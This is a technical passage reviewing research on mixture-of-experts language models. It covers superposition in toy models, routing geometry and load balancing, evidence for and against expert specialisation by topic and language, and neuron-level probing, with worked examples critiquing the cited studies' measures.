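Ten features form 45 pairs, and in the dense model any pair could interfere. In the MoE, only features in the same expert can interfere. If the eight features were split three, three and two, for example, only 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 pairs could. With k = 1, a single matrix Wᵉ acts on each input, so the directions in the other experts' matrices don't affect the result. Two features in different experts can therefore have the same direction without interfering.

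Separation doesn't remove superposition altogether, since eight features in six dimensions still have to overlap somewhere. It also makes the model miss a feature completely when an input contains one feature stored only in the first expert and another stored only in the second, because the router sends the input to just one expert. A dense model that stored both features would recover both, perhaps with some distortion.

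### Superposition as experts multiply

Chaudhari and colleagues then compared larger models with 100 equally important features. Each model had 20 dimensions in total.

| Model | Experts | Dimensions per expert | Experts run per input | Dimensions used per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| MoE | 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| MoE | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| MoE | 20 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The dense model had the most features per dimension. Models with more experts had fewer, approaching one feature per dimension. However, the dense model reconstructed its inputs better at every level of feature sparsity. Its loss was about 0.03 to 0.08 lower, and the gap narrowed as the number of experts rose.

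The MoE models had lower superposition partly because they stored fewer features. A model with 20 dimensions and one feature per dimension stores only 20 of the 100 features, while the dense model stored more and made fewer errors. The comparison also doesn't test routing sparsity, which the paper's abstract credits for the trend, because all three MoE models ran 20–25% of their experts. They differed in how finely the researchers divided the dimensions.

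The measure is ambiguous when k is above 1, because the paper describes pₑ both as the probability that an expert runs and as its average routing weight. The probabilities add up to k, which the factor 1/k cancels, but the routing weights already add up to 1. If the researchers used the weights, the reported values for the 10-expert and 20-expert models are too low by factors of two and five, respectively. The ambiguity doesn't affect the comparison between the dense model and the four-expert model, where k is 1.

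Chaudhari and colleagues attribute the result to idle capacity. A dense network computes every neuron even when most features are absent, so it gains by letting rare features share neurons. An MoE already skips unneeded experts, so it gains less from sharing.

They also describe an extreme case with no overlap. If an input never contains more than m features, a designer could build one expert for each possible combination of m features. That would take 190 experts for 20 features occurring two at a time, but about 17 trillion for 100 features occurring ten at a time. The construction proves that complete separation is possible in principle, but not that training would produce it or that it would be practical to build.

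### Gradual changes and the effect of initialisation

As a feature becomes rarer or more important, dense toy models switch abruptly between ignoring it, giving it its own dimension and storing it in superposition. Chaudhari and colleagues looked for the same phase changes in MoE models with two or three features and one or two dimensions per expert. The changes were more gradual, and some models had a middle range, roughly S = 0.48 to 0.7, in which neighbouring settings led to quite different arrangements. In each set-up with two experts, one expert became more monosemantic and specialised in the most important feature.

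Here the researchers matched the dimensions used per input rather than the total, so a model with three experts had three times the dense model's capacity. The extra capacity alone could explain why the MoE models kept features that the dense models dropped. Adding experts also lowered the average loss in this comparison. This comparison is closer to the one engineers care about, so the penalty of 0.03 to 0.08 is not good evidence that MoE language models perform worse than dense ones.

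The router's starting weights strongly affected how cleanly the experts divided the features. When each of four experts began with one of the four most important features, it stored that feature alone and without overlap. When each began with five features of mixed importance, it stored only the most important one or few cleanly. When all features were equally important, they all ended up in superposition.

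A larger test trained 100 models on 100 features, starting from ordinary random weights. Each model had ten experts with ten dimensions each. Of the 1,000 experts, 461 held no feature cleanly and 387 held exactly one. On average, each model held about seven features cleanly. Starting each expert with its own set of features raised the average to about ten.

Attribution depends on how well an expert's selection predicts its feature. In the randomly initialised models, an expert with one clean feature ran on 9.6% of all inputs, 17.9% of inputs containing that feature, and 67.2% of inputs containing only that feature. By Bayes' rule, the feature is only about 1.9 times as likely to be present when the expert runs as it is overall. Even in a model built for clean separation, the routing record was weak evidence about any one feature when several occurred together.

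Theoretical work helps explain why initialisation matters so much. If two experts are identical, blending them in any proportion gives the same output, so training doesn't push the router towards either one. *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) analyses when a router will amplify a small initial difference between two experts. In *Guided by the Experts* (2025), one MoE learns to imitate another, and the expert that best matches a target at the start quickly specialises in it while the others lag behind. Which expert learns which feature therefore depends partly on chance differences at initialisation.

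### Routing by the geometry of hidden states

The toy router receives each feature as a separate number, whereas the router in a language model receives only a hidden state, the normalised vector from the residual stream. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, argue that routing therefore depends on which hidden states lie close together, and that these groupings need not match human categories.

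Their derivation starts from the fact that the router is linear. If P is its matrix and hᵢ and hⱼ are the hidden states of tokens i and j, the two tokens' scores differ by P(hᵢ − hⱼ). Wang and colleagues split hᵢ − hⱼ into a part along the main directions of the hidden states, which a projection Π picks out, and a remainder. The length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, which gives

‖Phᵢ − Phⱼ‖ ≤ ‖PΠ‖ ‖Π(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖ + ‖P(I − Π)(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖

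Here ‖PΠ‖ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch a vector along the main directions. If the hidden states differ little in other directions, the last term is small, and tokens with similar hidden states must get similar scores.

Two states can be far apart and still get the same router scores. For example, if the router's vectors for two experts are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the states (2, 5) and (2, −5) both get the scores 2 and −2. With n experts, at most n − 1 independent directions can change the relative scores. So in a layer with 64 experts and a 1,024-dimensional stream, at least 961 independent directions have no effect on routing. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) isolates the directions that do affect routing, in order to compare routing between layers.

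In their abstract, Wang and colleagues call hidden-state similarity both necessary and sufficient for similar expert use, but the bound supports only sufficiency. Sufficiency also needs a qualification, because a tiny change can swap the ranks of two experts with nearly equal scores. When the researchers kept only 1,200 of the 2,048 directions in the hidden states, the top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens.

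Their measurements fit the one-way version. In the middle layers of five trained models, token pairs with similar hidden states had similar scores, but dissimilar pairs sometimes had similar scores too. Whole passages followed the same pattern. A passage of ordinary web text and a passage of mathematics tended to have less similar hidden states than two passages from the same source, which accounts for the differences in routing that other researchers have found between broad domains.

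Experts matched finer categories less well. Wang and colleagues recorded which experts three MoE models used on solutions that 60 different models had written to 30 competition mathematics questions. Two models' solutions to the same question shared about 60% of their most-used experts, no more than one model's solutions to different questions did. The writer's style seems to have affected which experts were used at least as much as the problem did.

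The 60% figure is harder to interpret than the comparison. It counts the experts that handle 80% of the selections. If a model used all its experts evenly, this would include 80% of them, and even two random sets of that size would overlap by about 67% (0.8/1.2). All the texts were about mathematics, so the test provides little evidence about whether routing separates mathematics from other subjects.

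Wang and colleagues found that the later layers of gpt-oss-20b used almost identical experts when reading a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. The choice of experts diverged as the model generated its answer to the question. They also cut the last two layers from 32 experts to the 12 that a single hand-written paragraph used most. This raised the loss on prompts by less than 10%, but raised it substantially once the text included an answer.

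They suggest that later layers represent what the model is about to write, and this model begins its answers similarly whatever the prompt. Removing the chat formatting weakened the effect, and a model without gpt-oss's reasoning format did not show a comparable collapse. Anyone who examines routing only on prompts could therefore dismiss experts that matter greatly to the answer.

### Load balancing and the shared direction

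The same geometry gives an account of load balancing. Wang and colleagues write each hidden state as h = μ + ξ, where μ is common to all tokens in a batch and the remainders ξ average to zero. For small scores, the softmax is roughly linear, so the average probability of expert e is about

1/n + (score of μ for e − average score of μ over all experts)/n

The probabilities are even only if μ gives every expert the same score. If μ gives two experts scores of 0.2 and 0, the average probabilities would be about 0.55 and 0.45. Balancing therefore trains the router to sort tokens by their differences and not by what they have in common. If the batch is a single document, its tokens share a subject, which would help explain why balancing over small batches weakens specialisation by domain.

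Wang and colleagues found signs of this in gpt-oss-20b, whose developers used a balancing loss, but not in a model balanced by other means. The two models also had different optimisers, so the difference may not be due to balancing. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* reports a cleaner test on two 1-billion-parameter models that differed only in how they were balanced. Depending on the layer, the average cosine between the router's vectors for different experts was 0.57–0.63 with a balancing loss and 0.13–0.32 with adjustable biases.

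The paper interprets the higher similarity as a loss of information that distinguishes the experts, but a component shared by all the vectors adds the same amount to every score and so does not affect routing. For example, the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8, while (0, 1) and (0, −1) have a cosine of −1, yet both pairs give the token (1, 1) scores that differ by 2. Wang and colleagues' account would therefore also predict high similarity if the router ignores the shared direction.

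Training shapes the hidden states and the routing together, so Wang and colleagues go too far in concluding that specialisation belongs to the hidden states and not to the routing architecture. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* shows mathematically that when a token runs on an expert, the gradients for the router's vector and for the expert's input weights both point along the token's hidden state, so both build up a record of the tokens that the expert has processed. The researchers also removed the router's direction from the experts' inputs in OLMoE while keeping the selection fixed. In 15 of 16 layers, the loss rose 1.6 to 54 times as much as when they removed a typical comparison direction. The experts in this model therefore also used the information that the router had used to select them.

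The same researchers replaced a learned router with a simple rule. Each expert kept a running average of the hidden states it received, and each new token went to the experts whose averages were most similar to its own hidden state, with a bias to balance the load. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 2.6%, so the router had evidently learned mostly to group similar hidden states.

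### Training on data with known groups

An experimenter who chooses the groups in the data can test whether the experts find them. *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (2025) proves that gradient-based training can get experts to do this under specified conditions. *Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision* (2026) reports that in a small image classifier, most experts became associated with one or two classes, while one or two experts served many classes. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) compares reward models, which predict what people prefer, on data with four hidden categories. Only the sparse MoE recovered all four without labels.

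However, the division among experts does not always match the labels people would choose. In *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts*, Nikolic, Oguz and Psaltis (2025) trained a model to compress and redraw 350,000 sketches of faces, eyes, cats, snowflakes and pencils. A shared encoder compressed each sketch, and a router chose which expert, a small decoder, would redraw it. The reconstruction error was around 15.7 with learned routing and about seven active experts, compared with 16.6 when the researchers assigned one expert to each labelled class.

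Some of the gain may come from having seven experts instead of five, but the divisions made visual sense. Cats drawn as simple faces went to the expert for faces. In a model with 23 active experts, horizontal, vertical and slanted pencils went to different experts. Labelling one of these experts "pencils" would be roughly right but would miss the orientation that distinguishes it from the others. Training was also fragile, and about half of the available experts never became active.

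*How Many Experts Are Enough?* (2025) and *STAR* (2026) use artificial language generated from known hidden states, but findings from such data may not carry over to real language. *MoE Routing Testbed* (Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues, 2026) instead uses equal amounts of data from Wikipedia articles in eight languages: German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic. Its standard model has one layer with 32 experts, four of which run on each token, so each language could have four experts of its own.

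Knowing the groups allowed Falke and colleagues to define two measures. Routing purity takes the largest share of each expert's tokens that comes from a single language, and averages it over the experts. Utilisation adds up each expert's share of the tokens but counts no expert for more than an equal share:

utilisation = Σ min(fᵢ, 1/n)

If four experts receive 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the tokens, their utilisation is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8. If 100%, 90%, 60% and 50% of their respective tokens come from each expert's main language, their purity is the average, 0.75. Random routing among the eight languages would give a purity of about 0.125. Researchers can calculate utilisation for any model, but purity requires agreed groups, which ordinary training data lacks.

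The testbed also has a reference router that sends tokens to experts by language. Digits, punctuation and many names appear in every language, so a classifier first picked out the tokens typical of one language. The model predicted text best when the reference router chose the experts for about half of the tokens and learned routing handled the rest. This setup beat every fully learned router that Falke and colleagues tested. Routing all tokens by language gave the worst result.

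The division followed human labels for the languages but not for the sketches, probably because the labels differ in how useful they are for the task. Text in Thai and text in Korean share few tokens or patterns. The label "cat", however, covers both a cat's face and a whole cat, which have little in common as drawings. Languages in different scripts are also easy to separate, because a router could tell most of them apart by recognising individual tokens, without using context or subject.

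Falke and colleagues tested 98 combinations of balancing method, strength and scope. When they balanced the load within single sequences, raising utilisation lowered purity. Balancing over up to 64 sequences allowed both to be high, and the choice of method made little difference. Limiting how many tokens an expert could accept, and dropping the rest, prevented specialisation. Since the architecture and data stayed the same, these results suggest that routing rules affect specialisation.

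In a model 35 times larger, trained on ordinary data, a wider balancing scope again lowered the loss, most of all on specialised text such as scientific papers. Falke and colleagues attribute this to better specialisation, but they could not measure purity there because the data had no known groups. A combined score for purity and utilisation had a rank correlation of −0.80 with loss on the eight languages, but only −0.28 for small models trained on the ordinary data. The researchers attribute the weaker correlation to noisy losses at small scale. Separating languages may also be less useful for data that does not divide that way.

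In a deeper version of the testbed, purity was low in the first MoE layer and highest in the last. This looks like the reverse of gpt-oss-20b, where unrelated prompts converged in the later layers. Both results would make sense if later layers reflect the text the model is about to produce, since a Thai article continues in Thai and gpt-oss begins most answers the same way.

### From reconstruction to language models

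As in the toy model, if two experts never run on the same token, the features inside them cannot interfere there. But current models run several experts on each token, and K3's 16 selected experts form 120 pairs in every layer. Each expert still has its own hidden neurons, but all the experts write to the same residual stream, where their outputs can overlap. The toy model avoids this problem because its output has a separate place for each feature. Chaudhari and colleagues also warn that their idea of an expert occupying a feature may fail when more than one expert runs per token.

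The toy input is also unrealistically clean. A language model's experts receive a stream in which features may already overlap, and dividing the next layer does not undo that. The experts are also far larger than the toy ones, which had between one and ten dimensions. Each K3 expert has 3,072 neurons and presumably handles many more features than that, so there can still be a lot of superposition within each expert even when there is less interference between them.

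Shared experts weaken the separation further because they run alongside every routed expert. They might still leave the routed experts cleaner, as DeepSeek hoped, but the toy models had no shared experts, so they can't be used to test this. The main toy comparison also left out load balancing, which can send similar tokens to different experts. Partly because of load balancing, *RouterInterp* (2026) proposes that one expert may serve several unrelated kinds of input.

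Some evidence from trained models supports the prediction that division reduces superposition. Herbst and colleagues found that neurons in experts were less polysemantic than neurons in dense models, especially when routing was sparser. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) used sparse autoencoder features to compare the 128 experts in each of three layers of a language model. Between 37% and 41% of expert pairs shared no features, and fewer than 1% had an overlap score above 0.05. The separation may be somewhat weaker than it appears, because an autoencoder can split one feature into several, so two experts that use the same feature may appear to use different ones.

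## Records of which experts trained models use

Anyone with the weights of a trained mixture-of-experts language model can record which experts its router chooses. Researchers have compared these records across subjects, words and languages, and reached quite different conclusions about how much experts specialise.

### Making and summarising a routing record

A researcher makes a routing record by running the model on a text and saving the router's output for every token at every MoE layer. The record can include just the selected experts and their weights, or the probabilities for all experts, including those that did not run. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 MoE layers and selects 8 of 128 experts in each, so one token produces 384 selections or 6,144 probabilities.

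Researchers then group the tokens, for example by subject or source (a domain), and average. A common measure, which Muennighoff and colleagues defined in *OLMoE* (2024), is the share of a domain's tokens that an expert runs on:

domain specialisation = (tokens from domain D on which expert i runs) / (all tokens from domain D)

If routing were perfectly even, each expert would receive k/n of a domain's tokens, where k is the number of experts used per token and n is the total number of experts. That share is 12.5% in OLMoE and 25% in Mixtral. Vocabulary specialisation is the same measure, calculated for a single vocabulary item instead of a domain.

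Other researchers calculate what share of an expert's tokens came from a given domain. Suppose an OLMoE expert runs on 50% of the tokens from scientific papers and 12.5% of tokens overall, and papers make up 10% of all tokens. By Bayes' rule, papers supply 0.5 × 0.1/0.125 = 40% of the expert's tokens. The other 60% come from other text, even though the expert runs on papers at four times its overall rate.

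### Topic and vocabulary in Mixtral and OLMoE

Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, looked for experts within Mixtral that specialize in subjects such as mathematics, biology and philosophy. They measured how often Mixtral used each expert in its first, middle and last layers on parts of the Pile, a large public text collection. Mixtral used its experts in very similar proportions for research papers from arXiv, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. The proportions differed only for a set of computer-generated mathematics problems, and only slightly.

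The patterns that did appear looked more like syntax. Mixtral often sent the word "self" in Python code to the same expert, and always sent the tokens for indentation to the same experts. Neighbouring tokens also tended to share experts. In the middle layer, two consecutive tokens had the same first-choice expert 24–28% of the time, compared with about 14% in the first layer and 12.5% for random assignment.

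Muennighoff and colleagues found much more specialisation in OLMoE. One expert in the first layer ran on nearly all arXiv tokens, and for particular domains many others were well above or below 12.5%, the rate if all experts were used equally. The model used its experts much more evenly on C4, a broad collection of web text. On the same measure, Mixtral's experts were close to 25% everywhere, which is the equal-use rate for that model, so the difference between the two models was not caused by measuring them differently.

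Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that Mixtral's developers made its experts by copying one dense network (a technique called upcycling), and that the copies stayed similar during training. This is a hypothesis, and Mixtral and OLMoE differ in other ways too. If the load is even, each Mixtral expert handles a quarter of all tokens and each OLMoE expert handles an eighth, which leaves Mixtral's experts less room to specialise narrowly.

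OLMoE's experts also specialised by word. In layer 7, one expert was the first choice for 98% of the occurrences of "Jesus" and about 80% of those of "God". Another was the first choice for "daughter" 78% of the time and for "father" 72%. A third was chosen mainly for units and measurements.

These preferences help explain the differences between domains. The expert for family words was among the most used on books, and the expert for measurements was active on both arXiv papers and computer code. Some apparent routing by subject may therefore be routing by word, since subjects differ in vocabulary. In later layers, the choice of expert depended more on the token the model was about to predict than on the one it had just processed.

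In *OpenMoE* (2024), Fuzhao Xue and colleagues found that their model's experts specialised little by domain or programming language but divided relatively clearly by natural language. Many individual tokens went to the same few experts whatever the context, a pattern they called context-independent specialisation.

### Later tests of topic and context

In newer models, expert selection depends less on the token alone. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde predicted the selected experts in one layer from the token's identity. The F1 score, which penalizes both missed and wrongly predicted experts and equals 1 for perfect prediction, was 0.56 for OLMoE but only 0.30 for gpt-oss-20b. Adding the previous token raised the scores to just 0.63 and 0.36.

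Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick placed the word "apple" in an everyday sentence and in a passage about programming. In the first layer, gpt-oss-20b selected many of the same experts in both cases, and in later layers it selected fewer of the same ones. The researchers attribute the OpenMoE result to insufficient training.

Weak routing by topic, on the other hand, also appears in gpt-oss-20b. *RouterInterp* repeated Mixtral's analysis on that model with about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile. In all three layers tested, most experts received tokens from each part at close to that part's share of the whole text. If OpenAI trained the model's experts from scratch, upcycling cannot be the only cause of weak routing by topic. Some experts did specialize strongly, for example in code or arXiv papers, but a few specialists are easy to overlook in a distribution over all pairs of experts and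 domains.

*Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (Do, Le and Tran, 2026) examined ten models with 3.8 to 120 billion parameters and concluded that domain-specific experts exist. A model can have some of these experts even if most of its experts are generalists, so the answer depends partly on how many a researcher requires.

### The standing committee

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim against specialisation. They argue that a small group of experts, which they call a standing committee, receives most of the routing weight whatever the subject. They studied OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which selects 6 of 64 routed experts and also has two shared ones. The text came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark whose 57 subjects they grouped into nine domains, such as mathematics, humanities, and business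 and law.

For each expert i and domain D, they calculated an expert contribution index:

cᵢ,D = average of Gᵢ(x) over the samples x in D

Gᵢ(x) is the probability that the router gives the expert. Despite its name, the index leaves out the size of the expert's output.

They then chose the committee for each layer as follows:

1. Rank the experts in each domain by the index, and give every expert outside the top k the rank k + 1.
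2. Keep the experts that are in the top k in more than 80% of the domains, which means at least eight of the nine.
3. Calculate the average and the variance of each remaining expert's rank across the domains.
4. Admit an expert unless another candidate is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Lower is better for both.

For example, suppose three candidates have average ranks of 1.2, 2.5 and 3.0, and variances of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.9. The committee includes the first two because the first has the better average rank and the second has the lower variance. It excludes the third because both of the others have a better average rank and a lower variance. The last step keeps committees small, and it can exclude an expert that is in the top k in all nine domains.

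Wang, Xu and colleagues compared domains using the Jaccard similarity of their top-k experts, which is the number of experts two domains share divided by the number that appear in either one.

| Model | Mean similarity between domains | Lowest similarity | Mean Gini coefficient | Gini if k experts share the weight equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
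| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

With k = 8, a similarity of 0.87 means two domains typically share seven or eight of their top eight experts. Two random sets of eight would share an average of 1 expert in OLMoE and 0.5 in Qwen3. The committees had one to five members and received up to 70.5% of the routing weight in a layer, although two members in a middle layer of OLMoE received only 30%.

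The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 if all experts have equal weight to nearly 1 if one expert has all the weight. Wang, Xu and colleagues interpret its higher value in Qwen3 as a sign that a larger pool of experts strengthens the dominant group. But if k of n experts share the weight equally and the rest get none, the coefficient is 1 − k/n. The reported values are only 0.01 to 0.02 above this, so most of the rise comes from selecting the same number of experts, eight, from a larger pool.

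### Reading only the last token

Wang, Xu and colleagues recorded routing at the last token of each sample unless they specified otherwise. In a multiple-choice benchmark, that token may be the same for every subject, for example the colon in "Answer:", and the model is about to produce one of the same four letters. Since routing in OLMoE's later layers reflects the next token, a chemistry question and a law question could use the same experts at the last token even if they used different ones at earlier tokens.

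Suppose a layer has six experts and selects two, and two exam questions have four tokens each. The router's probabilities are:

| Tokens | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, first three (each) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Law, first three (each) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Last token of both | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
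| Chemistry, average of all four | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Law, average of all four | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

At the last token, the top two experts are E and F for both questions, so the similarity is 1. Averaged over all the tokens, the top two are A and B for chemistry and C and D for law, so the similarity is 0. The experts therefore appear completely shared between the subjects or completely specialised by subject, depending on whether a researcher reads only the last token or averages over all of them.

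When Muennighoff and colleagues counted all tokens, they found that OLMoE used its experts fairly evenly on ordinary text from C4. If the same eight experts ran on almost every token, their rates would be close to 100%. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect that the committees reflect syntax shared by short benchmark questions.

Some of the committee study's evidence comes from other tokens. Words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" repeatedly activated committee experts, while technical terms were spread over many experts. However, Wang, Xu and colleagues required a word to do this in only three of the nine domains to count as a match.

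As a check, they also repeated the analysis on DeepSeek-V2-Lite using 1,000 C4 texts in ten languages, with the languages grouped into four domains. Each of the 14 layers they report again had a committee of one to four experts, with between 12% and 66% of the weight. An exam format cannot explain this concentration, although many web texts may end with the same punctuation.

However, most members of the C4 committees were not on the MMLU committees. Experts from the same layer's MMLU committee held only eight of the 28 places, and in six of the 14 layers the two committees shared no members. Chance would produce about one match rather than eight, so some experts do recur across very different texts. But the check supports a tendency towards concentration much better than it supports a single committee for all domains. Wang, Xu and colleagues do not report the similarity between the C4 domains,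 so the check has no figure to compare with the 0.87.

Membership was also sensitive to k, the number of selected experts. When k was reduced from eight to six in OLMoE and the procedure was repeated, only 39% of the original members remained. With k set to 12 or 16, less than 30% remained.

In a further test, they suppressed the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time, which cut correct answers from 39% to between 3% and 19%. They did not systematically compare this with suppressing other experts, so the test does not show that routing statistics predict the effect of removing experts.

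### How few experts dominate in DeepSeekMoE

Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2025) go further in *MoE Lens*, concluding that the expert with the highest routing weight can stand in for all six that DeepSeekMoE selects for a token. The model chooses those six from 64 routed experts and also has two shared experts. If routing were even, each routed expert would run on 9.4% of tokens. On English, French and mathematical text, only a few experts ran much more often than that, and very few handled more than half of the routing decisions.

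To test this, they compared two vectors in each layer. The first was the residual stream plus the top expert's output, and the second was the stream plus the outputs of all six. The cosine similarity was as high as 0.95 in some layers. When they converted both vectors directly into next-token predictions, the predictions were nearly identical.

Both vectors contain the same residual stream, which makes them similar whatever the experts do. For example, if the stream is (10, 0, 0) and two experts output (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2), the outputs are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. Adding the stream to each output gives (10, 2, 0) and (10, 0, 2), whose cosine similarity is 100/104 ≈ 0.96. The top expert could therefore have little in common with the other five even when the cosine similarity is 0.95. Comparing the experts' outputs without the stream would be a better test.

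The effect on prediction is more informative. Running only the top routed expert raised perplexity by about 5%, so the model could predict text fairly well without the other five. But the top expert, the shared experts or later layers may have made up for their absence, so the other five may still have added a lot to the stream in a normal run.

Other models spread the routing weight more widely. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) reports that in three models that process images and text, the weight fell smoothly from the first-ranked expert to the last. The top expert's average weight never exceeded 0.5, and even the lowest-ranked selected expert received an appreciable share. Routing was more concentrated for text than for images, but was similar across medicine, mathematics and satellite imagery.

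### Routing by language

Comparing routing across languages is cleaner than comparing it across subjects, because translations keep the meaning constant. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) used parallel texts in English and 12 other languages to study Qwen3-30B-A3B, gpt-oss-20b, Phi-3.5-MoE and OLMoE. For each text and layer, they averaged the router's full distribution over experts across all tokens. They then measured how far each translation's average diverged from the English one, adjusting for routing becoming more concentrated in later layers.

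The divergence was high in the first and last layers and much lower in between, so translations of the same text used similar experts in the middle layers. The pattern was clearest in Qwen3. Phi-3.5-MoE did not follow it in its first two layers. OLMoE, trained mainly on English, showed it only for languages it handled reasonably well, such as French and Chinese.

*Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026), by Yuxin Chen and colleagues, likewise finds language-specific processing in early and late layers. It also finds that related languages use similar experts.

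Models scored higher on reading comprehension in languages whose middle-layer routing was closer to that of English. The correlation between these scores and divergence from English routing was between −0.80 and −0.95 in OLMoE's middle layers, but weaker in gpt-oss-20b's, between −0.40 and −0.60. Similarity between languages may explain part of the correlation, although Bandarkar and colleagues judge that part to be small.

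Researchers tested the link between shared routing and performance in other languages by steering the router. They found experts that ran more often on English mathematics than on general text, then raised those experts' scores in the middle layers while the model solved problems in other languages. Average accuracy rose from 76.4% to 78.0% in Qwen3, from 57.5% to 58.9% in Phi-3.5-MoE and from 68.9% to 71.5% in gpt-oss-20b. Steering layers slightly outside the middle range made the results worse. The gains are small, but they suggest that the shared routing contributes to performance in other languages.

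Subjects showed a weaker, opposite pattern. Expert selection for medical and mathematical texts differed most from selection for general text in the middle layers. Bandarkar and colleagues also looked for experts selected at a rate at least 30 percentage points higher on a type of text than on general English text. No expert met this threshold for both a foreign language and one of the two subjects. This separation may partly reflect format, because the medical and mathematical data consisted of instructions and the general data did not.

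These results fit poorly with the committee study's check on C4, where the committees shared by the language groups had their largest shares of the weight in the first and second-to-last layers. Those layers are close to where Bandarkar and colleagues found the greatest differences between languages. The two studies used different models and measured routing differently. Bandarkar and colleagues did not rely on the last token alone, because routing varies considerably between tokens, for instance with part of speech and position.

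### Other choices that change the result

Averaging over all tokens can also understate an expert's preference for a subject, because it includes the generic tokens, such as digits, that Falke and colleagues treated separately. Suppose an OLMoE expert runs on 50% of the tokens typical of chemistry and 12.5% of the other tokens in a chemistry text. If the typical tokens make up 20% of the text, the expert's average is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 12.5% = 20%, which looks like a mild preference.

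Comparing full distributions can also give a different result from comparing selected experts, even for individual tokens. With four experts and k = 2, one token might have probabilities of 0.26, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.24, and another 0.24, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.26. The distributions have a cosine similarity of 0.997, but the tokens share no selected experts. Bandarkar and colleagues averaged probabilities to compare languages, because selection counts were noisier, but used counts to find specialised experts.

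Another choice is whether to record expert use for the text the model writes as well as for the prompt. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick gave the model Ling-mini three pairs of requests: different concepts explained in the same style, one concept explained in plain and in mathematical language, and mathematics problems to be solved in different languages. Expert use was almost the same within every pair while the model processed the prompts. Once it began to answer, expert use stayed similar in some pairs and diverged sharply in others, and the routing of the prompts did not predict which pairs would diverge.

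Even a complete record for both prompt and answer shows only which experts were used, not which neurons inside them mattered. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) selects the 6.25% or 12.5% of neurons inside the experts that are most important for a domain. Selections made from the same domain overlapped by 68–81%, and selections from different domains by only 19–37%, even when the importance score excluded the size of the routing weights.

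Two domains can share an expert and still rely on different neurons inside it. If domains differed only in routing, the neurons inside each expert would keep the same order of importance across domains, and the overlap between domains would be higher than the researchers observed in any of their 24 comparisons.

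## Probing neurons and labelling whole experts

A routing record does not show what an expert does once it runs. To investigate this, Herbst and colleagues, in a 2026 study at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested whether single neurons inside experts match human concepts more closely than neurons in dense networks do. They also had a language model describe each expert's job in a sentence. They conclude that experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX (a markup language for mathematical and scientific documents), rather than specialising in broad subjects or processing particular tokens.

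### How a k-sparse probe works

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the text from a network's activations. If a probe can distinguish verbs from other words using a layer's neurons, those neurons carry information about verbs. But if the probe can use every neuron, its success doesn't show whether the information is in one neuron or spread over hundreds. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, therefore limited their probes to k neurons. This k is the number of neurons, not the number of experts as in top-k routing.

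Herbst and colleagues applied the method to one component at a time, either a single expert or a whole dense feed-forward layer:

1. Collect tokens that have the concept and tokens that lack it.
2. Run the model and record the value hⱼ of every neuron j in the component at each token.
3. For each neuron, calculate aⱼ = |average hⱼ with the concept − average hⱼ without it|.
4. Keep the k neurons with the largest differences.
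5. Train a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on those k values alone, using 75% of the tokens.
6. Calculate the F1 score on the other 25%.

Suppose a component has three neurons whose average values are 2.0, 0.9 and 0.4 on verbs and 0.2, 1.5 and 0.3 on other words. The averages differ by 1.8, 0.6 and 0.1, so the probe uses only the first neuron when k = 1 and the first two when k = 2. If the probe marks 100 test tokens as verbs and 90 of them are verbs, its precision is 90/100 = 0.9. If it misses another 30 verbs, its recall is 90/120 = 0.75. The F1 score combines precision and recall as 2 × 0.9 × 0.75/(0.9 + 0.75) ≈ 0.82.

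If a probe does almost as well with one neuron as with 64, that one neuron carries most of the usable information about the concept. If the probe needs many neurons, the concept may be in superposition, but Gurnee and colleagues point out that a model might instead represent "living female soccer player" with three neurons, one each for living people, women and soccer players. A probe limited to one neuron (k = 1) would then do badly even though none of the three is polysemantic.

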